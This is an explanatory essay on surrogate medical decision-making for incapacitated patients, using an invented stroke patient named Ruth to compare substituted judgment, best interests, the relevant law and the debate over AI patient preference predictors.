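# Deciding for Patients Who Cannot Decide: Whether It Requires Their Values, and Whether AI Can Say What Makes a Life Worth Living

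## Deciding for a patient who cannot decide

In surrogate decision-making, one person, the surrogate, makes medical decisions for a patient who cannot make them. Stroke, injury, delirium, dementia and some mental illnesses can take away a patient's ability to decide, for a few hours or for good. Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, cite studies in which roughly a quarter to a third of adults in hospital lacked that ability when a key decision was due. On average, around 40 to 45 per cent of psychiatric inpatients lack it. Surrogates are usually told to choose as the patient would have chosen.

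Ruth, an invented patient, is the example throughout. At 45 she told her sister that she would never want to live dependent on others. At 66, after a first stroke, she wrote to a friend that her garden and her grandchildren were enough. She was able to make her own decisions on both occasions, and she never left instructions about treatment. She is now 71, and a second stroke has left her unable to communicate. Her doctors need a decision on a breathing tube, which would let a ventilator breathe for her, and on a feeding tube, which would carry food and water to her stomach.

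### Capacity, surrogates and advance directives

Decision-making capacity is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular medical decision at the time it must be made. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* notes that writers often divide it into understanding, appreciation (grasping that the facts apply to oneself), reasoning and choice, and that some add having values. Statutes tend to define it more simply. The Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Health-Care Decisions Act* (2023), a model law for the American states, presumes that adults have capacity. It requires that a person be able to communicate a decision, with reasonable help if needed, and understand the decision's nature and consequences, including its main risks and benefits. A diagnosis alone does not show that someone lacks capacity.

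Capacity is judged for "a particular medical decision." According to the drafters' comments on the American act, a patient may have capacity to accept food and water but not to make a more complex choice. She may know that she wants her daughter to decide for her but be unable to weigh the treatments her daughter will have to choose between. Capacity can also return, so a finding of incapacity based on delirium from an infection lapses once the infection clears. Ruth clearly cannot communicate a decision, but nobody can tell how much she understands. She could be found to lack capacity and still have her own view about the tubes.

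A surrogate is the person, usually a relative, who decides for a patient without capacity. Under the American act, this may be an agent whom the patient appointed in advance or a guardian with a court's authority. If the patient has neither, the act provides a default surrogate from a list of family members and others close to the patient. English law gives relatives less power. A person can appoint an attorney, and a court can appoint a deputy, but otherwise the treating clinicians decide. They must consult those who care for the patient or take an interest in the patient's welfare, and either side can bring a dispute to court, as the UK Supreme Court explained in *Aintree v James* (2013). Clinicians call a patient who has neither a surrogate nor an advance directive unrepresented.

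An advance directive is a document, written while a person has capacity, that states their treatment wishes or names a surrogate. The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, whom Funer and Hempeler quote, argued that writing a directive is itself an act of choosing as well as evidence of what someone would choose, and that it therefore carries more moral weight than a preference someone else infers, however carefully. Ruth's remark and her letter are evidence from which others would have to infer her preference. The American act allows spoken instructions, but they must concern the giving or withholding of health care, and Ruth mentioned only dependence.

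Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues (2025) observe in *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* that most people never write a directive. The directives that do exist often fail to address the situation the patient ends up in, because the writer has to guess, perhaps decades ahead, which illness will come, what treatments doctors will offer and what the odds will be. Someone who refuses "machines if I am dying" has not said what she wants if she has a stroke and may survive for years with a feeding tube. She may also have changed her mind since writing the directive.

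Part of the trouble is what the forms cover. The drafters of the American act report a common complaint that directives focus on specific treatments and give surrogates little guidance when something unexpected happens. Their new model form therefore also has room for goals and values. This probably helps, because a statement of goals covers far more situations than a list of treatments, but it leaves the surrogate to work out what those goals imply for a particular treatment.

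### The two standards

When no directive settles the matter, a surrogate can use one of two standards. Under substituted judgment, the surrogate chooses what the patient would have chosen if they had capacity. Under best interests, the surrogate chooses what is best for the patient, on some account of what is good for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* grounds substituted judgment in respect for autonomy and best interests in beneficence, the duty to do good. In the orthodox order of priority it describes, a surrogate follows a directive if there is one, otherwise reconstructs the patient's choice from their past decisions and values, and turns to best interests only when that information is missing or when the patient, like an infant, has never had capacity.

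Best interests has a reputation for being impersonal because decision-makers mostly used it for patients about whom they knew little. They asked what a reasonable person would want and looked to general goods such as comfort and freedom from pain. The encyclopedia entry argues that nothing in the concept requires this. Much of what is good for a person is getting or doing what she cares about, so a careful judgment of Ruth's interests would have to consider the garden. Refolo and colleagues also find a place for preferences under both standards. The two standards can still lead to different decisions. If Ruth would refuse the feeding tube, her refusal is decisive under substituted judgment, but under best interests it is one consideration, perhaps a heavy one, that a good enough prospect of recovery could outweigh.

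In *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp (2026) distinguish two elements of substituted judgment. The first is the factual question of what the patient would choose now if they had capacity. The second is the moral claim that the right decision is the one that matches the answer.

A person can accept either element without the other. Ruth's sister might feel certain that Ruth would refuse both tubes and still think it wrong to act on the refusal. Her friend might agree that Ruth's own answer should govern and have no idea what it would be. Some experienced surrogates reject the moral claim. Refolo and colleagues describe a study by Howard and colleagues, who asked 26 of them about software that predicts patients' preferences. Five opposed it because they thought decisions should follow the patient's best interests rather than substituted judgment. A more accurate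 prediction would not answer that objection, because better evidence about Ruth, whether from a relative or an AI system, bears only on the factual element. Whether the decision needs her values at all is a moral question.

### How the law combines them

The American act puts the standards in order. Section 17 requires the agent or default surrogate to follow the patient's directive and her other "goals, preferences, and wishes", as far as the surrogate knows or can reasonably discover them. The drafters' comment calls this substituted judgment and adds that wishes the patient expresses after losing capacity may count too. If the surrogate can find no direction or relevant wishes, the standard becomes the patient's best interest. Even then, the surrogate must give primary consideration to what the patient communicates now, in words or otherwise, and also consider her known values and the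 treatment's risks and benefits. A grimace during a procedure is therefore relevant, as is evident pleasure in an activity the treatment would prevent.

A model act has no legal force until a state adopts it. Delaware's governor signed the act into law on 30 September 2024, according to BillSponsor's *Delaware Senate Bill 309* (2024). The Utah provision that Justia publishes repeats the act's wording on best interest almost exactly.

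England uses a single test, best interests, which includes the patient's outlook. Section 4 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* (official text current to June 2026) requires the decision-maker to consider the person's past and present wishes and feelings, especially any relevant statement the person wrote while they had capacity. The decision-maker must also consider the beliefs and values that would be likely to influence the person's decision if they had capacity, and any other factors the person would be likely to take into account. These duties extend only to what the decision-maker can reasonably ascertain. The act does not define best interests because, according to the government's commentary, the range of decisions it must cover is too wide.

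In *Aintree v James*, the Supreme Court applied the section to Mr James, a gravely ill man from whom a hospital trust wanted a declaration that it could lawfully withhold several invasive treatments, including cardiopulmonary resuscitation. The Court said the statutory test was still one of best interests, but endorsed a Law Commission report that had called for the test to include "a strong element of 'substituted judgment'". Two judges in the court below had relied on what a reasonable patient would want. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that the purpose of the test is to consider matters from the patient's own point of view. "Recovery", for instance, could mean regaining a quality of life that Mr James himself would regard as worthwhile, even if he did not return to good health.

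Under the same judgment, a patient's wishes need not prevail, and even where a court can establish his past views, they "might well have changed" under the strain of his present illness. The evidence about Mr James showed at most that he would probably want treatment until it became hopeless. By the time of the appeal his condition had deteriorated so far that the Supreme Court accepted the declarations in the trust's favour. English law still does not fix how much weight wishes and values should carry. Series (2016), commenting on a later case, concluded that the law leaves this largely to the decision-maker's discretion. The main exception is a valid and applicable advance decision to refuse treatment, which binds the doctors.

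Article 12 of the United Nations' *Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities* requires any arrangement that affects how someone uses their legal power to decide to respect that person's "rights, will and preferences". The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which monitors the treaty, reads this as ruling out decisions based on an adult's best interests. Its *General comment No. 1 (2014)* states that where significant efforts fail to establish what a person wants, the decision must rest on the "best interpretation of will and preferences". The committee also calls on states to abolish substitute decision-making and support people in deciding for themselves. It objects to laws that remove a person's legal power to decide because she fails a test of mental capacity.

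In 2018 the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities corrected its definition of a substitute decision-making regime. A regime now needs only one of the listed features to qualify, where the earlier text required all of them. The American and English systems both appear to meet the corrected definition. The committee did not change the passage on best interpretation. Skowron (2019), in *Giving substance to 'the best interpretation of will and preferences'*, complains that the committee has given little guidance on what the phrase means, and that readers sometimes take the "best" interpretation to be simply the true one. This is a problem for anyone interpreting Ruth's will and preferences, because they have a remark and a letter that seem to conflict.

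### Preferences, values and ultimate goals

These laws list wishes, feelings, goals, preferences and values but do little to distinguish them. The differences matter a good deal for predicting what a patient would choose.

A treatment preference is a wish for or against a particular treatment in a particular situation, such as "No feeding tube if I have had a severe stroke." Ruth never expressed that preference. A value is something a person cares about and treats as a reason across many choices. Independence, for example, might affect where Ruth lives, whether she lets her children manage her money, and what she accepts from a doctor. An ultimate goal is something a person wants for its own sake and would use to judge whether their life is worth living. Sharing in her grandchildren's lives may be such a goal for Ruth, if her letter meant what it appears to mean.

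Choosing a treatment requires knowing the patient's prognosis as well as her values. Suppose Ruth values independence. If the doctors expect her to swallow again within weeks and go home, that value is a reason to accept the feeding tube, because it would help her return to an independent life. If they expect her to need nursing day and night for as long as she lives, the same value is a reason to refuse it.

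Even with the prognosis fixed, people can mean different things by independence. One patient may mean washing and dressing herself, while another means deciding how she lives, even if she needs a great deal of physical help. Other values compete with independence, and no single one of them settles the decision either. Devotion to family could lead Ruth to want every extra month with her grandchildren, or to want to spare her children years of caring for her. It is just as unsafe to infer a patient's values from her choice. Two patients may refuse the same tube, one because she dreads dependence and the other because she expects no benefit from it, and their choices would differ if the prognosis improved.

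The law already makes some use of these distinctions. According to the comments on the American act, a patient may have capacity to set the goals of her treatment but not to choose among the therapies that might achieve them. In *Aintree v James*, the Supreme Court described recovery in a way that comes close to judging success by the patient's own ultimate goals.

Applying that measure to Ruth means deciding what her two statements show. The Stanford entry on advance directives describes a patient who once valued independence most and who, with moderate Alzheimer's disease, has lost that commitment but still values her ties to her family. The dispute there is mostly over whether someone who has lost capacity can override the values she held before. Ruth had capacity both times, so her letter cannot be dismissed as the product of a failing mind. But the letter has more than one possible explanation.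 By 66 she may have stopped minding dependence. Or the first stroke may have been mild enough that she could still walk and garden, in which case being content with her life at 66 is consistent with what she told her sister at 45.

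## Whether the decision needs the person's values

Ruth's sister may never find out how the remark at 45 and the letter at 66 fit together. How much that matters depends on whether deciding about the tubes requires Ruth's values. People who say it does can mean any of three things: that without access to her values, nobody can make the decision, nobody can justify it, or nobody can be confident that it is the best one.

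These claims differ considerably in strength. Suppose an emergency doctor gives blood to an unconscious stranger, who turns out to be a Jehovah's Witness and would have refused it on religious grounds. The doctor was able to decide, and her decision was "justified", meaning that she can defend it to others given what she knew and could have found out. It was still probably not the "best" decision, meaning the one that was right for this patient, whatever anyone knew.

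### Decisions without access to the patient's values

Doctors and parents decide for newborns every day. Wilkinson and colleagues note that the usual standard for infants, and for some older children with severe cognitive disability, is the patient's best interests. Parents have a large say, but they usually may not choose something likely to cause serious harm. Much the same reasoning applies to adults who have never had capacity. Hardly anyone thinks these decisions are indefensible because the patient has no considered values to consult. So it is false, as a general claim, that surrogate decisions cannot be made or justified without the patient's values.

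That does not settle Ruth's case, because a newborn has no view of life for a surgeon to contradict. An unrepresented patient, who has values that nobody at the bedside knows, is a closer comparison. *Should We Provide Life-Sustaining Treatments to Patients* describes two approaches. In some jurisdictions the decision-maker takes the perspective of a "reasonable person" and chooses as most people would for themselves. In others, including Israel under its law on dying patients, the decision-maker presumes the patient wants to go on living unless there is proof otherwise.

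Either rule gives a doctor a decision and a defence for it, but the two rules can lead to opposite decisions for the same patient. If Ruth were unrepresented and her doctors expected her never to regain awareness, a presumption in favour of life would support both tubes, while a reasonable person might well refuse them.

Knowing a patient's wishes also seems to change what doctors are willing to do. *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments* (2026), a review, summarises a survey by Asai and colleagues that gave Japanese physicians hypothetical cases. Only 3 per cent would withdraw artificial feeding and fluids from a patient with no family to reconstruct his wishes, against 17 per cent when there were prior wishes and the family agreed. Most would have continued feeding in either case, and because the wishes and the agreement came together, we cannot tell which of them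 mattered. But a patient who would have refused the tube is probably more likely to get it if nobody can speak for him.

*Reconceptualizing the Experience of Surrogate Decision Making* (2009) describes surrogates as making a genuine decision only when they do not know what the patient preferred. Surrogates who do know are reporting that preference.

### Objective goods and the argument from welfare

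On some accounts of best interests, even the best decision doesn't require the patient's values. An objective account holds that some things, such as being alive and aware, being comfortable and having company, are good for a person whether or not she cares about them. *A Mixed Judgment Standard for Surrogate Decision Making* describes the best-interests standard this way, as requiring the choice that objectively advances the patient's interests. On such an account, Ruth's sister would need to know the prognosis, how much pain to expect and what Ruth could still do. She might need to know that Ruth likes being outdoors, but only as a fact about what gives Ruth pleasure.

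This is most convincing when one option is clearly better, as when antibiotics would cure an otherwise fatal infection in someone likely to recover fully. It helps less with Ruth, whose tubes may give her extra months of life but with less comfort and independence. A list of goods doesn't include how much weight each one should get, so if her sister does not use Ruth's weights, she will use her own, the doctors', or most people's.

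Broström and Johansson (2007), in *Is hypothetical consent a substitute for actual consent?*, warn that people trying to do what is best for a patient can end up assuming that life is worth having no matter what, or that a severely disabled person must have a poor quality of life. The National Council on Disability, which advises the American government, went further in a 2019 report that *Surrogate Wars* quotes. It argued that in disputes over whether treatment is futile, "only the patient's value judgments regarding quality of life should matter".

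These worries rest on an argument from welfare, which starts from the premise that what is good for someone depends partly on what she cares about. Suppose two women have the same stroke and the same prognosis of about two years in a nursing home, awake and able to recognise visitors but unable to walk or swallow. One has wanted above all to watch her grandchildren grow up. The other has always lived alone by choice and found visits a strain. A feeding tube would give the first woman much of what she wants and the second little. A surrogate who knew neither of them could not expect to choose well for both.

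If the premise is right, a surrogate who doesn't know the patient's values can reach the best decision only by luck. But the argument supports only a weaker claim about when a decision is justified. Ruth's sister can defend relying on goods that most people share if she has looked for evidence of Ruth's values and found none, but not if she has left Ruth's letter unread in a drawer, even if her choice turns out well. American and English law make about the same distinction. Because of the word "partly," someone can also accept the whole argument and still think that relief from severe pain is good for Ruth whatever she values.

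### The argument from autonomy

Under the argument from welfare, a good enough outcome can outweigh Ruth's own view. Overriding her view is harder to justify under the argument from autonomy. Adults with capacity may refuse treatment that would do them good, and under this argument they keep some of that authority after losing capacity.

In *Clarifying substituted judgement*, Phillips and Wendler (2014) consider someone with slowly worsening Alzheimer's disease. Just before she loses capacity, her doctors follow her decisions even if her family strongly objects. Phillips and Wendler find it odd to suppose that her family's preferences could override her values as soon as she can no longer evaluate probabilities well enough.

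They accept that one part of autonomy, liberty, has gone. By liberty they mean freedom from interference with one's choices, including choices that are unwise or at odds with one's own values. An unconscious man who left no instructions has no choices to interfere with. Hospital staff could leave him untreated on a trolley in the corridor without interfering with his choices, but this would not respect his liberty.

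Phillips and Wendler think there is still value in having one's life follow a course that reflects one's own values. They conclude that a surrogate should choose the option that best promotes the life the patient valued, including the influence she wanted to have on other people. They call this the endorsed life approach.

Deciding by a patient's values does not always lead to the choice the patient would have made. Phillips and Wendler imagine a patient who always avoided injections and now needs intravenous antibiotics, which she would decline if she could decide. If she avoided injections because of a religious belief that invasive procedures violate something sacred, the surrogate has a strong reason to decline on her behalf. But if she had a fear of needles that she thought baseless, regretted and never managed to overcome, her past refusals give the surrogate no reason to withhold the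 antibiotics. The surrogate therefore has to know both what the patient preferred and what she thought of those preferences. Phillips and Wendler add that several options will often fit a patient's values equally well, so there may be no single right answer.

If this argument works, a surrogate who disregards Ruth's known values wrongs her even when the result is good for her. But the argument covers only people who once had capacity. Phillips and Wendler expressly exclude children and adults who never had it, so decisions for those patients must have some other basis.

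### Choosing for someone and letting them choose

Several critics doubt that a decision made by someone else can respect a patient's autonomy at all. Broström and Johansson ask which of the usual reasons for letting people make their own choices still apply to a choice the patient would have made but did not.

Most of the reasons for letting people make their own decisions do not apply to patients who cannot decide. People often enjoy being in charge, but a patient in a permanent vegetative state feels nothing, and a confused patient's feelings depend on what she wants now. Making choices helps children become autonomous, but it will not restore capacity to someone with dementia. It may be good for people to be responsible for their decisions, but a patient does not become responsible for a decision merely because she would have made it.

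The fact that people tend to know better than others what is good for them may also give little support to substituted judgment, although it seems a stronger argument. Doctors benefit from a patient's self-knowledge by asking her. When she can't answer, a surrogate has to work out what she would have said, and may be no better at that than at judging directly what would be good for her.

The remaining argument is that choosing for oneself is valuable in itself, and that following a hypothetical choice preserves some of that value. Broström and Johansson answer with the case of a patient who has capacity. If her doctor treated her as she would have chosen, but without asking her, most people would call that paternalism and regard it as the opposite of respect for autonomy. It is hard to see why the same conduct should count as a mild form of respect once she is unconscious.

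Broström and Johansson say this only shifts the burden of proof, and it does seem to. It is less effective against Phillips and Wendler, because Broström and Johansson take autonomy to mean people making their own choices and set aside accounts on which autonomy consists in a person's deepest values guiding what happens to her.

Annoni (2024), in *It is not about autonomy*, raises a similar objection to the personalised patient preference predictor (P4), a proposed AI system that predicts a patient's preference from their own words and records. Annoni argues that respecting autonomy is not the same as delivering the "right" treatment. Suppose a P4 correctly predicts that Ruth would refuse the feeding tube, so her doctors do not insert one. Ruth gets what she would have chosen, but she has not made the choice herself, and a more accurate system would not change that.

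Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Respecting formerly autonomous persons*, reconstruct a further argument of Annoni's about patients who have capacity. If acting on an unconscious patient's presumed values is enough to respect her autonomy, it should be enough for a conscious patient too. A doctor could then give a patient with capacity a placebo without telling her, on the reasonable assumption that she would prefer it. That would plainly violate her autonomy, so acting on presumed values cannot be enough to respect it.

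Earp and colleagues, who proposed the P4, reply that how to respect a patient depends on what she is able to do. While she can choose, her choice has priority, and a secret placebo undermines it. Once she cannot, others should look first to her directives and then to the values she held when she had capacity. Earp and colleagues agree with Annoni that an unconscious patient has no current autonomy and that respecting autonomy involves more than satisfying preferences. But they maintain that a decision informed by her values shows more respect for her former autonomy than one based solely on other people's view of her interests. They also point to accepted practices that lack explicit and specific consent at the time, such as following advance directives, using stored tissue under a broad consent, and treating unconscious patients in an emergency.

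The reply deals with the placebo case, because the doctor wrongs that patient by not asking her, and nobody can ask Ruth. The comparisons with directives, broad consent and emergency treatment are weaker. Someone who signs a directive or a broad consent form has made a decision, which Ruth has not, and a doctor can defend emergency treatment by the patient's interests alone. Earp and colleagues show that doctors can use a patient's values when she cannot choose without being permitted to deceive patients who can, but they do not quite show that using her values is a way of respecting autonomy.

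The wider debate remains unsettled. Starke and Jox (2024), in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*, also conclude that digital twins, computer models of individual patients, do not respect autonomy. McFarland (2025) disputes that AI predictors and autonomy are fundamentally incompatible, drawing on AI-powered psychotherapy, where patients have been more willing to disclose personal information. Greater candour might well improve a prediction, but that alone does not answer Annoni's objection, which would apply even if the prediction were certain.

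Annoni still thinks a P4 could be worth building, because it might honour a patient's unique identity or relieve the burden on surrogates. Broström and Johansson suggest something similar about substituted judgment in general. Mourners who pick a hymn because the dead woman would have liked it are honouring her, though nobody thinks she has a right to plan her own funeral. If surrogates consult a patient's values for this kind of reason, they don't need to know those values as precisely. Avoiding a decision the patient would never have made may matter more than identifying the exact one she would have made.

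Both sides would have Ruth's sister look for Ruth's values, but the dispute still has practical consequences. A predicted refusal is much harder to override if it has the authority of Ruth's autonomy than if her doctors would follow it to honour her.

### Combining values with interests

In 2010, Daniel Sulmasy, a physician and ethicist, and Lois Snyder of the American College of Physicians proposed a model called substituted interests, which does not depend on winning the argument about autonomy. It merges the steps of the orthodox order into a single judgment, in which the surrogate promotes the good of the patient as a unique individual, taking account of her "authentic values, wishes, and real interests".

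In an interview for Medical Ethics Advisor's *Surrogate model focuses on substituted interests*, Sulmasy said that clinicians often cut the process short by asking straight away what the patient would have wanted, which "we know we can't know very well". Relatives are much better able to say what kind of person the patient is and what she values. In the model, relatives contribute that knowledge, the physician makes a recommendation, and they decide together. The paper cites evidence that families are less satisfied and more distressed when clinicians simply hand them the decision. Sulmasy and Snyder acknowledged that researchers would need to study whether their model did any better.

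A good decision here requires the patient's values, but they do not always settle it. Phillips and Wendler give the example of a Jehovah's Witness who very much wanted a life without blood products. Under the endorsed life approach, he should not receive a transfusion. Under substituted interests, as they read it, the surrogate must ask whether the harm of the transfusion is smaller than the benefit of a longer life. The answer might be yes for a young man with decades ahead of him and no for an old one. This reading comes from proponents of a rival approach, but any standard that weighs values against other interests must allow some results like this. The two approaches will usually agree when a patient's values and other interests favor the same choice.

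*A Mixed Judgment Standard for Surrogate Decision Making* proposes another way to use the patient's values without predicting what the patient would choose. The surrogate asks, "what would I decide if the patient's values were my own?" In the paper's example, Phil is a retired philosopher who lived for intellectual inquiry and his family but became so anxious in old age that he avoided even minor decisions. A stroke leaves him permanently unconscious on a respirator. His daughter reasons from his lifelong values herself, so she doesn't have to work out whether to imagine the confident Phil or the anxious one. She decides to stop the respirator.

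This makes the surrogate's task easier, but it lets her temperament influence the decision. A cautious daughter and a bold one could agree completely about what Phil valued and still reach different conclusions.

### Patients who would rather others decided

The case for consulting Ruth's values has so far rested on the assumption that she would want them to govern, but many patients would let others override their wishes. In 1992 Sehgal and colleagues asked 150 dialysis patients whether they would want dialysis to continue if they developed advanced Alzheimer's disease, and how much leeway a doctor and surrogate should have to override that answer in the patient's best interests. Thirty-nine per cent would allow none, 31 per cent would allow complete leeway, and the rest chose "a little" or "a lot".

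Puchalski, Zhong and colleagues (2000), in *Patients who want their family and physician to make resuscitation decisions*, found stronger support for delegation in existing data on inpatients at five American teaching hospitals. Patients chose between having their own stated preference about resuscitation followed if they lost capacity and having their family and physician decide. Of 513 older patients, 70.8 per cent preferred to leave the decision to family and physician, as did 78.0 per cent of 646 seriously ill patients. Those who did not want resuscitation were more likely to delegate, so some of them were accepting a risk of being resuscitated against their stated wishes. Kim and Kjervik (2005), in *Deferred decision making*, report a similar figure, 77 per cent of 362 seriously ill patients in pain, but their data came from the same research programme and so add little independent support.

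Support for delegation may look firmer than it is when people are given only two choices. *Using a self-directed workbook to support advance care planning* (2021) reports answers from 44 care-home residents who had more options. Twenty-one wanted family and friends to follow their directives exactly, nine were uncertain, and ten were comfortable with departures from them, especially if following the directives would cause the family undue burden or suffering.

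A directive's default option can also affect how binding patients think their instructions are. *Structuring healthcare advance directives* (2023) compared Chinese cancer patients near the end of life whose directives had different default options. Of those whose form defaulted to comfort care, 30.2 per cent thought their relative must follow the instructions, compared with 6 per cent of those whose form defaulted to extending life. If a default can change the answers that much, many of these patients probably had no settled view about how binding their instructions should be.

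People do not seem to grant surrogates leeway merely because they have never thought about the question. *How Important Is 'Accuracy' of Surrogate Decision-Making for Research Participation?* (2013) examined whether people would let a future surrogate depart from their stated wishes about joining medical research. It compared a control group with people who took part in democratic deliberation, in which participants learn about an issue and discuss it. Deliberation made people more willing to grant leeway for a study involving a lumbar puncture, and this increase was still present a month later, though the increase for a vaccine study faded. Even for a high-risk gene-transfer study, 71 per cent of those who had deliberated would grant leeway a month afterwards. Joining a study differs from refusing a ventilator, so this figure may not apply to Ruth's decision.

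Culture is a poor guide to any individual's view. *Preferences for life-sustaining treatments and advance directives among heart failure patients* (2026), a systematic review, found that over half of the patients studied preferred surrogate decision-making, particularly in Asian populations. Yet *End-of-life care values and treatment preferences among Japanese breast cancer patients* (2026), which compared 218 patients with 324 of their relatives, found the patients endorsed autonomy-related priorities more often than their families did. A relative who assumes a Japanese patient would want the family to decide could easily be wrong.

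The surrogate therefore has to know about a patient's wish to delegate. That wish usually expresses values too, such as trust in one's family or reluctance to burden them. Phillips and Wendler discuss a criticism of substituted judgment involving a patient who would have her ventilator removed if she could decide, but would rather stay on it than leave a relative with the guilt of ordering its removal. A surrogate who knew only that she would refuse the ventilator would get her wishes wrong.

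The surrogate also has to know what the patient meant by delegating. "You decide" might mean "work out what I would want, but don't worry about getting it exactly right", "do what you think is best for me", or "do whatever the family can live with." Only the last meaning largely frees the surrogate from considering the patient's other values. The choice that Puchalski and colleagues analysed does not distinguish between these meanings.

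A patient's clear wish about who should decide can justify a decision without any prediction about treatment. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, list respect for patients' treatment preferences and respect for their preferences about who decides as separate considerations, and ask which matters more. Someone who bases surrogate decisions on autonomy has good reason to put an actual delegation ahead of a predicted treatment choice, because the patient made the delegation. Ruth made no such delegation, and her sister cannot treat the lack of a directive as permission to use her own judgment.

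### What Ruth's sister would need to know

Every view requires a prognosis. Beyond that, the demands on her sister vary widely.

| View | What her sister needs to find out | If she cannot find out |
|---|---|---|
| Substituted judgment as usually understood | Whether Ruth would accept each tube now, given the prognosis | She turns to best interests |
| Endorsed life | What kind of life Ruth valued, including her effect on her family, and whether she stood by her dread of dependence | She may choose any option that fits what she does know |
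| Substituted interests | Ruth's character, values and interests, to set beside the doctors' recommendation | She and the doctors rely more on Ruth's other interests |
| Honouring the person | Enough about Ruth to recognise a decision she would never have made | She has good faith to offer, but little that is particular to Ruth |
| Objective best interests | How much pain, awareness and enjoyment Ruth can expect | Ruth's values were never needed |
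| Delegation | Whether Ruth wanted her to decide, and on what terms | She cannot assume that Ruth gave her leeway |

On every view except the objective one, Ruth's sister would do well to start by asking people who knew Ruth why she dreaded depending on others. If Ruth was afraid of burdening her children, it matters whether they would be the ones caring for her. If she could not bear the thought of strangers washing her, a nursing home would be hard on her however often the grandchildren visited. Once her sister knew the reason, she might know enough to choose under the endorsed life approach, or to weigh Ruth's interests with the doctors. Under substituted judgment as usually understood, she would still have to work out what Ruth herself would have decided about each tube.

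## What the question "what would the patient choose?" asks

To answer the hypothetical question, "What would this patient choose now, if they had capacity?", Ruth's sister has to imagine Ruth as she is now but with her capacity restored, imagine telling her the prognosis and what each tube would do, and work out what she would choose. The answer seems to be a fact about Ruth, but at every step her sister has to fill in something the question leaves open.

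English courts first used the question in the nineteenth century, to decide how to spend an incapacitated man's money. Phillips and Wendler explain that courts could spend it only for his own benefit, so they could not help a relative in need even when he would clearly have wanted to. Asking what he would have done let them avoid this restriction. But Broström (2007), in his doctoral thesis, *The Substituted Judgment Standard*, reports that the courts were inconsistent. They sometimes asked what "any reasonable lunatic" would have done and sometimes what this particular man would have done if reasonable. The answers might well differ if he had been a lifelong miser.

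### Giving the patient her capacity back

Imagining that a patient has capacity can remove the reason for the decision. If Ruth could weigh treatments and tell her doctors what she wanted, that might be because she had never had the second stroke, and then she would not need a feeding tube.

The philosopher Edward Wierenga raised this kind of objection in 1983 with a real case, which Nagasawa retells in *Proxy Consent and Counterfactuals*. Brother Joseph Fox, an 83-year-old member of a Catholic religious order, suffered massive brain damage during a hernia operation in 1979 and could no longer breathe without a respirator. He had told his community that he agreed with Pope Pius XII, who accepted withdrawing a respirator only when the patient was "deeply unconscious" and "completely hopeless". A judge concluded that Fox would have the respirator stopped if he were competent. Wierenga pointed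 out that a competent Fox would be conscious, so by the rule he accepted, the respirator should stay on.

In the earlier case of Karen Quinlan, a young woman in a persistent vegetative state, the chief justice had imagined her "miraculously lucid for an interval", with the same prognosis and aware that she would soon relapse. This hypothetical keeps the patient's illness, but a miraculous awakening is also a new circumstance. Fox had never said what he would want if he woke up, and he might have asked his doctors to keep the respirator running in case the lucidity lasted.

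Deborah Barnbaum later proposed a repair, which Nagasawa refines, based on possible worlds. These are complete ways things might have been, and philosophers use them to analyse "if" sentences. On this analysis, "if Fox could consent, he would agree" is true when he agrees in the world most like ours in which he can consent. The repair separates the person who chooses from the patient whose treatment is at stake. We imagine Fox awake in that other world, deciding for the Fox in this one, who is unconscious and beyond recovery. He can then agree to withdrawal without breaking his own rule.

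That seems to solve Wierenga's puzzle, but we can be confident of Fox's answer mainly because he had commented on a case very like his own, something Ruth never did.

### Which Ruth her sister should imagine

After imagining Ruth with capacity, her sister still has to decide what else is true of the imagined Ruth. Broström, Johansson and Nielsen (2007), in *What the patient would have decided*, argue that substituted judgment is "indeterminate in content" for this reason. The usual wording specifies only that the patient is competent, not how competent she is, what she believes and values, what mood she is in, or what is going on around her as she decides. People's choices vary with all of these, so until someone specifies them, the question may have several answers.

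*A Mixed Judgment Standard for Surrogate Decision Making* considers three ways to imagine what a patient would choose if she had capacity. Ruth's sister could imagine Ruth when she last had capacity, but many people lose capacity slowly, and their last competent decisions may be among their worst. She could imagine Ruth at the height of her powers, but that may have been decades ago, in very different circumstances. Or she could ask what Ruth would characteristically do. Broström and colleagues apply this option to the case of a man who was mildly depressed for most of his life, and whose characteristic response would probably be not to decide at all.

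She could also combine conditions that are recent, favourable and typical enough, or imagine an ideal decision-maker with Ruth's values. *A Mixed Judgment Standard for Surrogate Decision Making* objects that no such patient has ever existed, and that it is hard to see how following an imagined person's choices respects a real patient's autonomy.

Suppose Ruth's doctors expect that with both tubes she will live for some years, awake and able to recognise her family but dependent on others for nearly everything. Her sister first imagines Ruth as she was a year before her first stroke, when she was healthy, looked after herself and had had no reason to take back what she said at 45. This Ruth refuses both tubes when told the prognosis.

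Then her sister imagines Ruth with several years of disability behind her. If the first stroke was serious, this is Ruth at 70. If it was mild, her sister has to imagine the experience, just as she imagines Ruth able to decide. This Ruth has learned which kinds of help she minds. She still has the grandchildren and can sit in the garden, and she accepts both tubes.

The second Ruth is plausible. In the Harvard Gazette interview *Should AI be used in end of life medical decisions* (2025), the bioethicist Rebecca Weintraub Brendel said that a year after some devastating injuries, even quadriplegia, people report a better quality of life than before. The first Ruth is not confused, badly informed about the prognosis or unusually upset. Both specifications are reasonable, but they give opposite answers.

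Requiring the imagined patient to know all the relevant facts does not settle whether the second Ruth has authority unless someone has already decided what counts as information. Andersson and Johansson, in *Substituted decision making and the dispositional choice account*, describe a reconstruction in which the patient is "fully aware of what it would be like to live with" the likely results of each treatment. If people can learn what a disability is like only by living with it, supplying the facts turns the first Ruth into the second. If they can learn it from others' reports, the first Ruth might listen to people who have adapted, believe them, and still refuse because she does not want to become someone who is content with that life.

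Broström warns against confusing a preference about a hypothetical situation with a hypothetical preference. Ruth's remark at 45 was the first kind, a preference she really had about a future she was imagining. It doesn't answer the question "what would the patient choose?", which is about the preference she would have now under conditions that have never existed.

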